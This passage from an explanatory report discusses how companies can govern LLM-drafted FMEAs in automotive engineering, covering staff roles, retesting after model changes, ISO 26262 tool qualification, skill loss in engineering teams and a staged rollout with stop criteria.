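Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also warn that supervising agents could become exhausting. They write that software engineers are starting to lose the pleasure of solving small problems and are left with an intense and rather hollow job of checking. The concern comes from software engineering; they did not measure fatigue in their experiment at GKN, where both engineers found the agent's actions easy to follow. It could plausibly apply to FMEA, where an engineer might have to check 200 fluent rows in an afternoon. A company could limit the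 number of rows per session and plant errors to see whether people miss more of them towards the end.

### Staff, and what happens when the model changes

Developing the agent at GKN exposed gaps in the written procedures it depended on. Experienced engineers had been filling these gaps from memory, and someone had to write down the missing steps. An FMEA tool will need the same kind of work on rating scales, definitions and lists of current controls, which is too much for the IT department alone.

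| Person | At the start | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA process owner | Decides what the tool may read and write | Decides whether to use the new version |
| Product engineers | Write test cases with the expected answers | Judge the answers that differ |
| Software or data engineer | Connects the systems and records every run | Reruns the tests |
| IT security specialist | Approves the hosting and access rights | Checks new terms and data flows |
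| Quality or safety manager | Assesses whether the tool needs qualification | Repeats the assessment |

In a small company, one person may hold two of these roles. The process owner should be an engineer, because a software supplier can't judge whether the new version's severity ratings make sense.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the model, the prompt, a connected tool or the documentation changes. Each test case should run at least ten times before deployment, and more often if the task is critical. If an agent passes all k runs of a case, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is

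p = 0.05^(1/k)

Five passes in a row show a success rate of at least 50%, 29 show at least 90%, and 299 show at least 99%. This assumes the runs are independent, and it applies only to the case tested.

Testing a new model version on 100 cases, with ten runs each, produces 1,000 answers. At six minutes per answer, checking them all would take 100 hours. A program can compare ratings and part numbers with the expected values, and an LLM can suggest which failure modes match, with engineers checking a sample. The company should budget for this work whenever the supplier releases a model the company wants to use or withdraws one the company already uses.

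### Who signs, and what the signature covers

The AIAG & VDA handbook treats FMEA as the work of a cross-functional team. For a design FMEA, the team usually includes a facilitator, the design engineer, and people from areas such as systems engineering, testing and quality, with others joining as needed. Management provides the time and people and is responsible for accepting the risks. The handbook recommends that management review at least the failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and a High or Medium Action Priority. An LLM can supply material for the team, but it can't accept risks for the company.

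ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, also requires companies to assess whether a fault in a software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or prevent someone from finding one. They must then assess how likely they are to prevent or catch such a fault. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| Could the tool cause or hide an error? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Level | Qualification |
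|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 | Not required |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not required |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Lower | TCL3 | Required, with stricter methods for the most critical systems |

The level depends on how a company uses the tool. Suppose an LLM drafts the FMEA of a brake controller and leaves out a sensor failure. If the engineers only edit the draft, they could easily overlook the omission, and TCL3 seems the right level. If they first write their own analysis and then use the LLM to look for gaps, a fault in the LLM can't remove anything they found, and the company has a reasonable argument for TCL1. An assessor may still disagree, particularly if the engineers' own analysis has become a formality.

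LLMs are difficult to qualify. ISO 26262 allows a company to build confidence in a tool from past use, but only for the version it used, so that confidence doesn't carry over to a new model. The company can also validate the tool by testing, but the same version may give different answers to the same prompt. Andreasyan and colleagues describe repeated qualification after updates as a recurring cost even for compilers, which are far more predictable. A company should at least keep to one exact model version and record it with each draft, along with the prompt and the name of the person who accepted each row.

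Pradas-Gómez and colleagues cite three documents from 2024 on AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the closest to FMEA tools because it covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 concerns AI inside road vehicles. The European aviation regulator's concept paper gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. None of the three specifies what share of failure modes an LLM must find before an engineer may rely on its draft, so for now the company has to make its own case to its customer or assessor that the LLM finds enough of them.

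### What a team loses when it stops doing the analysis

In the pump example, someone in assembly is most likely to know about the mineral-oil grease. At an FMEA meeting, that person hears about the new seal and may object. If one engineer accepts an AI draft without a meeting, the company depends on the tool having processed the assembly instructions.

Qasaimeh, Alcantara and colleagues (2026), in *Build DFMEA using Generative AI based on Product's Requirements and Field Returns*, write that an FMEA usually takes five to seven people several sessions. They aim to cut that time by 80%, which is a goal rather than a measured result. Some of the time goes into typing and formatting, which can be cut without loss, and some goes into explaining the design to colleagues from other departments. In the IBM trial, one expert produced each FMEA in about four hours, which saved time on both the typing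 and formatting and the explaining.

Engineers may also lose skills. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues distinguish dexterity, such as knowing a program's file formats, from judgment about whether a result makes physical sense. They are content for the agent to take over dexterity. But engineers partly acquire their judgment through routine work, and a junior engineer who has never derived a failure mode will find it hard to recognise that one is missing. The GKN engineer who went step by step learned about the task while using the agent. This suggests that how people use a tool affects whether they learn from it, but the evidence comes from only two engineers.

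One could object that teams often do little thinking that AI could replace. A team that treats FMEA as a compliance exercise, copying last year's table and changing the product name, learns nothing from it. An AI draft could help such a team, because people often find it easier to criticize a list than to write one from scratch.

How AI affects a team's understanding of the product depends a lot on how the saved hours are used. Team members may understand it better than before if they spend those hours discussing the difficult failures, but they will understand it less if management cuts the hours from the schedule. Zheng (郑, 2026), in *把“在中国定义”落到工程流程，AI造车先过奥迪验证关*, reports that Audi's new technology centre in Shanghai has committed to not cutting its schedule. Its head, Feng Siyuan, said that AI already improves workflows there but will never shorten validation, and that development will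 continue to take at least 24 months.

A company can check whether its teams still understand their FMEAs. A month after sign-off, it can ask each team member separately to name the five most serious failures and explain their causes and controls without looking at the table. It can also count the design changes that each FMEA led to. If the tables get longer while the number of design changes falls, the company is producing more documentation and less analysis. The team itself should still derive the functions and examine the interfaces between departments.

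### Introducing the tool in stages

A company can start with uses where a mistake does little harm, and give the tool more to do only after it has passed a test. The thresholds below are suggestions. The company should set its own before each stage begins, while nobody has an interest in a particular result.

| Stage | What the tool does | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Finds past FMEA rows and work orders, and changes nothing | It finds the right record in fewer than 40 of 50 test searches, or shows anyone a document they have no right to see |
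| 2. Review | Comments on finished FMEAs | It finds fewer than 24 of 30 planted serious errors, or engineers reject more than half of its comments |
| 3. Drafting | Suggests rows after the team has written its own list | Reviewers accept more than one in ten planted errors, or the team's own lists become clearly shorter |
| 4. Connection | Proposes rows whenever a requirement or part changes | More than 5% of drafts refer to the wrong part or version, or a single unapproved row gets into a released FMEA |

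Stage 1 also shows whether the part numbers and access rights are in order, which the later stages depend on. In stage 2, a result of 24 out of 30 means the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so the company should keep planting errors and combine the results over several FMEAs. Stage 3 takes the longest, because a team's lists may take a year to shrink and one product is too few to show a trend.

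Stopping means going back to the previous stage until someone has found and fixed the cause. When the model version changes, the company should repeat the tests for every stage it has reached, even if the supplier calls the update minor.
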